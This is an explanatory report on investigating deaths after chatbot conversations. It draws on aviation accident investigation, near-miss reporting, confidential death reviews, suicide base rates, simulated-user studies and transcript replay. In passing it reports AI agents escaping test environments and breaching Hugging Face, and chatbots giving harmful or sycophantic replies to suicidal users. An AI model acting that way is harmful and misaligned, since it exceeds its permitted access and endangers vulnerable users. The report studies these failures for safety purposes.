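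The board does not employ experts on every aircraft, so it names outside organisations as "parties" to the investigation. They usually include the airline, the manufacturers, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Their specialists join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers may not take part.

The groups write factual reports, which go into the record. Only NTSB staff then analyse the cause. According to a U.S. Coast Guard instruction, the parties cannot take part in this stage, but they can submit their own written conclusions. Because the facts and the analysis are separate, a reader who rejects the board's explanation can still use its evidence.

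Finally, the board's five members vote on a probable cause and on safety recommendations. Flying magazine illustrates the process with the 2014 crash of a Gulfstream business jet in Massachusetts, which killed seven people. The pilots had tried to take off with a device still locking the flight controls. The board's list of contributing factors included the FAA's failure to notice that the device did not meet the agency's own certification rules. Data from earlier flights also showed that the pilots had skipped the full check of the controls before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. An investigator who looked only at the last flight would have missed that this was a habit, much as someone who reads only the last night of a chat can miss how it developed.

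The board could criticise the FAA because it is not part of that agency. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine a system whose regulators might be at fault.

### What the recorders changed after the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Reporters soon had a public recording of the control tower's radio, in which the controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet and the crew replies that they have the aircraft in sight. Listeners could reasonably conclude that the crew had received the instruction and failed to follow it.

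The helicopter's cockpit recorder gave investigators reason to doubt this. The crew had pressed their microphone key for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, so they may not have heard the words "pass behind the". President Trump had also said, correctly, that the helicopter was flying too high. It was at about 278 feet, and the limit was 200. But later tests on similar helicopters showed that their altimeters could read around 100 feet too low, so the crew may have believed they were within the limit.

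By January 2026, the board's account had moved well beyond the crew. Its head, Jennifer Homendy, said that inaction by government agencies and other systemic failures had contributed, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). The board faulted the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*

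The tower recording captured what the controller sent, and the cockpit recording captured what reached the crew. A chatbot transcript is closer to the tower recording. It contains every word the chatbot produced, but its only evidence of how the user took those words is the user's replies.

The board cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it tracks and grades the responses, which makes a refusal public. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the board rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses after the Washington collision. The FAA had not agreed to require a system that, according to Homendy, could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before impact. Coroners in England and Wales can also demand a response to their prevention reports, but nobody grades those responses in this way.

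### Why the board's conclusions stay out of damages suits

Federal law bars the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The board's regulations apply this ban only to its conclusions, so both sides may use the factual reports. Board investigators may testify about what they observed, but not about their opinions.

The rule follows from the investigation's purpose. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* cites the regulation under which the board investigates without adverse parties and does not set out to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. If jurors could read the probable cause, they might defer to the board instead of deciding for themselves. Airlines and manufacturers would also treat the investigation as the start of the trial, so their engineers would tell investigators less.

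Under the same rule, an investigation of Adam Raine's death could have given his parents an authenticated transcript and the company's own safety scores to use in court. They would still have needed their own experts to prove that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Investigators found that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. *Secret is safe*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, adds that the other airline, United, had reported the incident, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

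The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of this failure. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all use it to report unsafe situations. The FAA funds the system, but NASA receives and analyses the reports. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explained that this arrangement would protect people's anonymity and so bring in more information.

People who report within ten days can avoid an FAA penalty for a minor, unintentional violation, though the FAA may still record that they broke a rule. This gives people a reason to report near misses, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

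NASA's analysts may contact the reporter for more detail. They then remove the names of people and companies, and replace the airport with the invented code "ZZZ". According to Boldmethod, an aviation training site, NASA returns the identifying strip at the top of the form to the reporter as proof of filing and destroys the original report.

As with the incident databases, the number of reports does not measure how often events happen, because it can rise when people report a larger share of them. Several people may also report the same event, and the offer of immunity draws reports from people who fear a penalty.

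After the Washington collision, the board could calculate a near-miss rate because it had FAA data on 944,179 commercial flights at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, or about 16 per 1,000 flights, an aeroplane and a helicopter had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had this information before the crash, so collecting near misses does little good unless someone has to act on them.

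### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Air crash | Death after chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The crash is conspicuous, and the operator must report it | Relatives may find the chats months later, or never |
| Recording | Regulators require standard recorders built to survive a crash | The company decides much of what it keeps |
| Custody | The board takes the recorders | The company holds the original records |
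| Re-running events | Engineers can use simulators and test parts | A tester can re-run the model if the company kept it, but cannot re-run the person |
| Outside experts | Airline, manufacturer, union and regulator often have opposing interests | The company may be the only one that knows the system well |

The biggest difference from aviation is how hard it is to determine what would have happened if the chatbot had responded differently. Engineers can work out whether a jet would have cleared a fence if the pilots had braked three seconds earlier, because metal and air behave the same way each time. No such calculation can show whether Adam Raine would have gone to his mother if ChatGPT had told him to. Pilots' decisions raise similar problems, and the board's findings about them are less certain than its findings about broken parts. But in a chatbot death, nearly every causal step between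 the last message and the death may take place in one person's mind.

The NTSB told Congress that it was working on more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents. Its *FY2027 Budget Submission* puts its staff at 416 in September 2025, down from 445 in the 2024 financial year. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. A body that investigated 1,000 of those deaths a year would cover about 2% of them, and nobody knows how many of the rest involved a chatbot. It would have to choose its cases. If it chose only those already in the news, its selection would reflect the biases of the press, so it should also take a random sample.

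Aviation itself falls short of this model. Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation, questioned the board's reliance on outside help when fewer than 100 investigative staff had to handle more than 1,200 aviation events a year. Safety advocates in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) say that national agencies worldwide have published too few accident reports to produce the recommendations that could make flying safer.

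The independence of air accident investigators is a good model for investigating deaths that may involve a chatbot. In the preamble to its 2010 law on air accidents, the European Union explains that an independent authority helps avoid conflicts of interest and outside interference. Both are at least as likely when the company under investigation holds the evidence. Preserving evidence early also suits chatbot cases, but it needs a different trigger. An airline learns of a crash at once, but a chatbot company would need a coroner, police officer or relative to tell it that a user had died.

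An investigator can also identify which reply preceded a death and which safeguard failed without assigning blame or deciding who is liable. The investigator would often have to leave open whether the reply contributed to the death.

Aviation's practice of collecting near-miss reports would be worth copying, particularly because survivors could help explain why someone did not act on a chatbot's reply. But the incentives would have to change. A pilot reports partly to avoid a penalty, whereas someone who survived a suicidal crisis has broken no rule and may fear being sent to hospital, so confidentiality would matter more to them than immunity. An employee who reported a dangerous pattern in a chatbot's replies would mainly need protection from their employer.

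Removing identifying details would also work differently for chatbots. NASA removes company names, and the European Union includes organisations in its definition of anonymisation. But the company and exact model version are among the facts a chatbot researcher most needs. The conversation is also much harder to disguise, because details of someone's family, illness and work can identify them even after every name is removed.

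### Proposals for an AI incident investigator

Research groups have already proposed copying other industries. In March 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasised reporting AI incidents to an independent outside organisation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged the UK government to collect incident reports and investigate the root causes of major ones.

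Interest grew in 2026 after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. He also proposes rules on what data developers must preserve, trials of a "safe harbour" to encourage candid early reports, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise. The brief responds to failures by agents, so its proposals would help bereaved families only if lawmakers defined a serious incident to include a user's death.

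*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency stronger powers than the NTSB has. The agency could demand whatever it needed to find the root cause, and AI companies would have to make the security and safety changes it recommended. This would avoid the problem of ignored recommendations. But an agency that sets the rules may be reluctant to find that its rules contributed to a death, a conflict Congress tried to remove in 1974.

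*Beyond Training* (2026) reports a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU AI Act from liability and to set up independent authorities to investigate incidents. Companies currently investigate their own incidents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI providers have no specific duty to report what they find.

*'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that experts called in September for a new US federal investigative agency. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November bill that would set up such a board. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2022 to study major hacks and loosely modelled on the NTSB, is a discouraging precedent. It could not compel evidence, some of its members worked for technology companies, and in January 2025 the department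 dismissed all the members in the middle of an investigation.

Other plans focus on regulating models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but it mentions no separate accident investigator. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. That is a reporting channel within government, so it would not provide independent investigations.

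None of these proposals appears to have a published cost. The NTSB asked for about $145 million for the 2026 financial year to cover every form of transport. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models. An organisation investigating chatbot deaths could start with a far smaller budget, but it would need staff who can interview bereaved families and staff who can test language models, and both are expensive.

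As of December 2026, no country appears to have an independent body dedicated to investigating AI incidents, including deaths after chatbot conversations. But the NTSB, an independent agency, does investigate road crashes involving automated driving. Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates* reports that the agency opened an inquiry in June into a fatal Tesla crash in Texas.

### Capture, accountability and privacy

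An investigator that relies on a company's engineers may come to see the evidence as they do. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB, found that the party system works well under most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that could compromise an investigation or appear to. In aviation, the parties often check one another, because a manufacturer has an incentive to point out an airline's poor maintenance. When only the chatbot company understands the model, no other party can challenge its engineers. Excluding the company from the analysis would help, but the company could still influence which records investigators request and how they interpret them. The investigating body would need its own technical staff and direct access to the model.

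Families might also lose accountability. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that inquiries into the Hugging Face breach could build OpenAI's defence for it if they study the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions. An inquiry into a chatbot death could make the same mistake if it found that a model had validated a delusion but did not ask who approved the model's release. A badly designed inquiry runs this risk, but no-blame investigation does not require investigators to ignore management. The NTSB routinely examines organisations. After a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines jet in 2024, it cited the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance" as a contributing factor.

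An overly broad safe harbour is the more serious threat to families. Aviation's immunity mostly protects individuals from a regulator's penalties for small mistakes, and it excludes accidents. Giving AI companies immunity from damages in return for reporting a death would go much further, and would most benefit the companies with the most to hide. Protecting near-miss reports while still allowing lawsuits over deaths would be closer to aviation's model.

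Privacy is harder to reconcile with public findings. Congress bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit sound recordings, but the board publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. Investigators of chatbot cases could likewise quote only the few messages on which their reasoning depends. But pilots know that they are being recorded, while someone confiding in a chatbot may never have imagined that anyone else would read the messages. Relatives may also disagree about publication, and the dead person may have wanted to keep the conversations from all of them.

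### Confidential reviews of deaths

Medicine has a model that may suit these deaths better than aviation's. Doctors in England and Wales began confidential enquiries into maternal deaths in 1952, and the programme now covers the whole UK. Specialists read anonymised records of women who died during pregnancy or within a year afterwards, and judge whether better care may have changed the outcome. They make this counterfactual judgement about suicides too, which are a leading cause of death in the later months after birth.

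Similar committees in the United States call a death preventable if reasonable changes would have given at least some chance of averting it. That threshold is far below the balance of probabilities used in civil courts. It is sensible for deciding what to improve, but if a committee judged 80 out of 100 deaths involving chatbots preventable, that would not mean chatbots contributed to 80 deaths.

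Confidential review avoids several difficulties of the aviation model. Reviewers are used to deaths that happen in private and have many causes, and they publish patterns across cases without exposing any one conversation. A review panel could include both psychiatrists and people who understand language models. Britain's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide has studied online activity in this way. It found suicide-related online experience in about a quarter of the deaths it examined among people aged 10 to 19 between 2014 and 2016. That finding depended on what earlier investigators had noticed.

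Reviews of child deaths would be the easiest place to begin. English law already requires one for every child who dies, and American states have their own review teams. Adding questions about chatbots to these reviews would take little work, but they would not cover adults such as Sophie Rottenberg. Unless the law also required companies to provide transcripts, reviewers would often have the medical notes but not the chatbot conversations.

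## Transcript studies, experiments and population data

In the hypothetical case of Tom, a review panel with the full transcript could see that the chatbot gave a bad reply when it advised him to leave his sister in peace. To say that the reply contributed to his death, the panel would also have to believe that such replies can change what a suicidal person does. Otherwise, the death could have followed the reply by coincidence.

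There is some evidence that words can raise the risk of suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2020 and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the one or two months after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. But a chatbot's replies are addressed to one person and can discourage suicide as well as encourage it, so researchers need to measure the effect of these replies directly.

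### How many users would die anyway

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the world suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the latest year with estimates, as UN News (2025) reports. If ChatGPT users died at that rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, the number of users who died by suicide each year would be

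900,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 80,000.

That is about 1,500 a week. Many of these people would leave a recent chat history on their phones, and some families would find it.

The estimate depends on the users' ages. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) describes the figure of 8.9 as age-standardised, meaning WHO recalculated it for a standard mix of ages. ChatGPT's users have a different mix. OpenAI bars children under 13, who very rarely die by suicide, so the true figure could be higher than 80,000. But the users probably include a smaller share of old people than the general population does, and old people have high suicide rates in many countries, so it could be lower.

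The estimate also depends on where users live. WHO's regional rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to all 900 million users, those two rates would give 36,000 and about 104,000 deaths. The rates are also uncertain. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, only 86 of 183 member states have registration data good enough to use directly, and officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent.

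The number of users has also grown to 1.2 billion a week, OpenAI reports, which would raise the estimate to about 107,000 deaths. However, Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. The calculation also assumes that users were no more distressed than other people before they opened the app, which nobody has shown.

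Even if the estimate is wrong by half, it is much larger than the few dozen deaths that people have publicly linked to chatbots. The number of those deaths alone is therefore not enough to establish whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide or are safe. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by only 1%, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. Most of the extra deaths might never be reported in the news, and nobody could identify the people whose deaths were prevented.

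### OpenAI's figure of 0.15%

In most of the publicly known suicides linked to chatbots, the person had talked to the chatbot about dying. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That would be 1.35 million people out of 900 million users.

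OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The review *AI in Psychotherapy* applies this rate to 2.4 billion messages and arrives at 12 million a week, but 0.05% of 2.4 billion is 1.2 million.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag matches in real conversations. The company warns that the system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. OpenAI did not publish the error rates, but a hypothetical example shows how much a small one matters when cases are this rare. If 1,000 of every million users express suicidal intent, and the system catches 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of the other 999,000, the false alarms add about 700 people. The system would then report 1,500 users, or 0.15%,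 when the true figure was 0.10%, and nearly half of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI called its figures an initial analysis and said that they "may change materially".

The weekly figure also cannot give a yearly total, which could be anywhere from 1.35 million, if the same people are flagged every week, to 70 million, if different people are flagged each week. It leaves out users who hide their intentions, and it doesn't cover ChatGPT's replies or what happened to the users afterwards.

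The coincidence calculation can also be limited to the flagged users. If they died by suicide at ten times the world rate, a group of 1.35 million would have about 1,200 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. Ten times may be far too low. Robert Litman's figure of three or four deaths per hundred high-risk people over two years would imply more than 20,000 deaths a year. So some deaths are also likely to follow long conversations about suicide by chance. An investigator learns more from what the chatbot said, and would learn most from whether people who died had received worse replies than equally suicidal people who lived. OpenAI may have the conversations needed for that comparison, but it would need to find out which users had died.

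### What people say to chatbots

Outside researchers have to rely on conversations that users agreed to share. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how much clinical language it contained, and how severe the distress was.

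The result depended almost entirely on the definition. An identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem in 1,317 conversations (0.21%), while mental health came up at least in passing in 30,394 (4.90%). Both figures cover conversations about mental health in general, so the similarity between 0.21% and OpenAI's 0.15% of users is a coincidence.

The larger figure, 4.90%, may be inflated. McBain and colleagues checked the model against human reviewers on 370 conversations. The model flagged 87% of the conversations that reviewers judged to be about mental health, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. At that error rate, it would flag about 31,000 of the 620,699 conversations even if none concerned mental health, which is roughly the entire broader total. The check may not match the broader definition exactly, and the real error rate must have been somewhat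 lower, but a substantial part of the 4.90% could be false positives.

WildChat's users had also agreed to let researchers record and publish their chats in return for free access. Someone planning to die, or hiding an illness from relatives, might well have used another service. The collection has no record of what happened to its users, so researchers cannot use it to link types of reply to outcomes.

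Surveys can reach people whose chats remain private. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to turn to various sources of help if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants said they would be less likely to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or professionals. Those more willing to use a chatbot were also more willing to use anonymous online sources, but their willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated to their willingness to ask friends, family or professionals. After Heo and colleagues adjusted for each person's general readiness to seek help, those more inclined to use chatbots were less inclined to contact friends.

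That last result is equally consistent with chatbots taking the place of friends, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes happened to her daughter, and with people turning to chatbots because they have no friend they could tell. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between the two, and 58 people are too few to support firm conclusions about any one source of help. Respondents also reported only what they intended to do, and people in a crisis may act differently.

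HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of adolescents in a study used chatbots when they felt sad, nervous or stressed, and that most did not tell their parents they were seeking such advice. A parent's belief that a child never confided in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the child did not.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit groups about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. Language models helped to sort the posts by theme. Addiction and dependency accounted for 176 posts, while 56 were mainly about harm to mental health or harmful replies. Like the accounts sent to the Human Line Project, the posts cannot show how common any harm is. They are more useful for deciding what to ask in a proper survey, such as what happened when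 someone tried to stop.

### Tests with simulated users

Researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal people to dangerous replies, but they can write messages in the voice of a suicidal person and see how a chatbot responds. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. In each scenario, the user's messages grew more disturbed in stages taken from clinical theories. In the suicide scenarios, the user moved from pain and hopelessness towards the ability to make an attempt.

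The team ran every scenario on four models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 and Sao10K's Euryale. They then used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to assess whether each reply made further harm more likely. It classified 37% of the replies as making things worse, 53% as improving them and 10% as neutral.

In the 37% figure, "worse" is GPT-5-mini's rating of a reply, not a measured effect on a person. The team wrote the user's side of each conversation in advance, so the simulated user deteriorated however well the chatbot answered. GPT-5-mini also rated each reply without the conversation that led to it, although a sentence that is harmless on the first day can be dangerous after weeks of shared delusion. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* illustrates how much length can matter with a widely reported 2023 session in which the Microsoft Bing chatbot's boundary-crossing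 replies came late in the dialogue. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that the chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to the harm in the 18 cases, but those cases came from public reports, which cannot establish this. The simulations assume that the chatbots contributed, so they cannot be evidence for it.

The study shows that models available in 2025 often produced replies that another model judged harmful, and it identifies situations worth testing again. Three of the four models have public weights, so anyone with a copy can still run them. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and a result for GPT-5 may not hold for either.

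Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested more recent models on a narrower question. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide scale, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended help from outside the conversation, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The researchers then had the user change the subject to medieval history, to test whether the chatbot would return to the user's suicidal thoughts unprompted.

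Across all 17 chatbots, the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, nearly always by naming a crisis line or another specific service. After that, the chatbots differed enormously. The average number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended help was 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
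|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

It is hard to say which of these chatbots is safest. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its advice but hardly ever asked whether the user was in danger. Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time but rarely mentioned anyone else who could help. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped repeating their advice sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five cases where the team could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. The chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of these, although suicide prevention courses teach laypeople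 that understanding such barriers is central to persuading someone to accept help.

It may not be worse for a chatbot to stop urging someone to call for help, since a person who has refused five times may leave if it repeats itself. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), which tested the open model OLMo-2-32b, warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation when someone mentions suicide can make them feel dismissed and less willing to look for help elsewhere. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to call. Clinicians don't always agree about single replies either, and those who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

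These results make a count of crisis-line referrals less informative to investigators. If nearly every chatbot gives a crisis line at the first mention of suicide, a referral in a transcript is weak evidence of how the rest of the conversation went. That applies to OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's chats, although he was using GPT-4o, which Nepal and colleagues did not test.

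All 17 models were publicly available in September, but by mid-October the identifier that the researchers had used to reach one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had been retired. The tests also bypassed the companies' apps, which may add their own instructions and filters. Every simulated user refused in the same words, whereas real people explain themselves, hesitate and change their minds.

### Trials, follow-up studies and signs of benefit

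Only studies of real people can show whether conversations change their risk. Ideally, researchers would assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, so that the two groups started out equally distressed on average. But suicide is so rare that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the world rate, from 8.9 to 17.8 per 100,000 a year, would need about 265,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 10% rise would require more than 18 million in each.

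Trials therefore measure symptoms, and several results are encouraging. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, or to a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot group's symptoms had improved more. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, an October 2026 study of a mental health chatbot that involves human clinicians, cites a few studies in which such tools improved symptoms or well-being. But Therabot was built for treatment and had staff who monitored its conversations and stepped in when necessary, unlike a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses alone.

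Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran what is probably the most relevant large trial of ordinary ChatGPT use. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice, and to talk about personal or impersonal subjects. Participants chose how much to use it, and those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonelier people may have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot and did not set out to measure suicidal thoughts.

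Evidence about suicidal people themselves is thinner. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3% of them said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The respondents were satisfied enough to still be using the app, there was no comparison group, and nobody can check what they would otherwise have done. Relatives who say that a chatbot caused a death are also making an unverified claim about what would have happened without it, so it would be inconsistent to accept their testimony and dismiss the students'. Speaking of Suicide describes a woman whose suicide note ChatGPT argued against point by point, and her case belongs with the students' reports as evidence that a chatbot may have helped.

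How much good a chatbot does also depends on what it replaces. *Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 evaluation of how language models handle crises, notes that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants. A mediocre reply could help someone who has nobody else to ask but leave someone who would otherwise have called a friend worse off. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if chatbots contributed to some deaths and prevented others.

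National statistics are unlikely to settle whether chatbots contribute to suicides. The United States has roughly 49,000 suicides a year, so 500 additional deaths caused by chatbots would raise the total by only 1%. The American rate rose by about 5% between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to explain much of that. Researchers might learn more from sudden changes to chatbots, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. If many more flagged users died in the weeks the update was live than just before or after, that would be some evidence that it contributed. However, the update affected everyone at once, so anything else that happened in those weeks could explain the difference.

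Studies that follow the same people over time can at least show what came first. One found that young people's distress came before their dependence on AI. Researchers would learn more by asking people about suicidal thoughts every week or so and collecting their chats in between. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study like this on general-purpose chatbots.

Only a company could run the most promising experiment. Companies often release updates to some users before others. If OpenAI gave a better safeguard to a random half of its flagged users first, and then checked official death records, it could measure the effect on deaths directly. Assuming again that flagged users die at ten times the world rate, detecting a fall of one fifth would take about 400,000 people in each group, followed for a year. OpenAI's estimate implies that it flags more than that in a week. The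 obstacles are consent, privacy and patchy death records across countries. Some people would also object to withholding a safeguard from anyone, though gradual releases already do that. The experiment would measure the safeguard's effect, but if better replies prevented deaths, that would show that replies can affect whether users die.

### Replaying the conversation

Unlike these designs, which study groups, replay examines a single conversation. A language model's output is partly random, so the same message can get a different answer each time. To learn whether the answer in the transcript was typical, investigators would take the model snapshot, a preserved copy of the exact version and settings, and feed it the whole conversation up to and including the person's last message. They would record the reply, then repeat the process many times, starting afresh each time. People who did not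 know which reply the dead person had received would then sort the results.

In Tom's case, investigators would stop the transcript where he writes that his sister would be better off without him and that he might ring her, then generate the chatbot's next reply 200 times. If six replies agreed with him and advised him to leave her alone, and the other 194 urged him to call, the harmful reply would have an estimated probability of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%, and Tom would have been unlucky to receive it. If 150 replies discouraged the call, the estimate would be 75%, and anyone who wrote what Tom wrote, after the same months of conversation, would probably have received much the same advice.

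A rare reply can still have contributed to the death, because it is the one Tom read. Investigators who ask what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently usually have to invent the different answer. Here, because the reply was rare, they would have 194 examples of what the same chatbot would normally have said.

Nor does a low probability at one moment mean that the product was safe. If Tom had reached 50 similar moments over the summer, each with an independent 3% chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one would have been

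1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

Investigators could also run the same conversation on a later model. If that model never discouraged the call in 200 runs, the result would suggest that a safer design was possible, although the model's true rate of discouraging the call could still be nearly 2%.

The replay has to reproduce the whole system Tom was using, not just the model. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots in March 2026, 100 times each through the public app and 100 times through the direct connection that software developers use. The models were GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. For the questions that clinicians had rated riskiest, the chatbots gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps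 and 24.8% of the time through the developer connection. A direct answer is not always harmful, but with a gap this large, investigators who tested the model without the app's hidden instructions, filters and memory of earlier chats might conclude that a dangerous reply was common when almost no ordinary user would have seen it.

The starting point of the replay also matters. By September the transcript contains months of the chatbot's own replies, which influence what the model writes next. A harmful answer could be typical at that point only because of an unusual answer in July. Investigators can test this by starting from several earlier points, but each run is reliable for only one reply, because after that Tom would have been responding to a different message. They could have another language model play Tom, as researchers do in simulations, but it would write what it predicts a man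 like Tom would write.

So the replay can show that the chatbot would nearly always have urged Tom to ring his sister, but not that he would have rung her, because he is dead and his side of the conversation is fixed. The best evidence of how he would have responded comes from outside the model, and includes the night in May when the chatbot gave him a number and he called it.

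## Reaching a causal finding about one death

Someone still has to combine the replay, the phone call in May and the rest of the evidence into a judgement about Tom's death. Drug safety specialists make a similar judgement when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, and they have developed dozens of methods for it. None works for chatbots without changes, but some parts are worth borrowing.

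### Scales for drug reactions

In *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024) identify the WHO-UMC system as one of the two most widely used methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. The system is named after the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden. An expert reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories.

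| Category | What it requires, in brief |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the event, it is a recognised reaction, and the patient responded as expected when the drug stopped |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the response to stopping makes clinical sense |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
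| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | More data are needed or under examination |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

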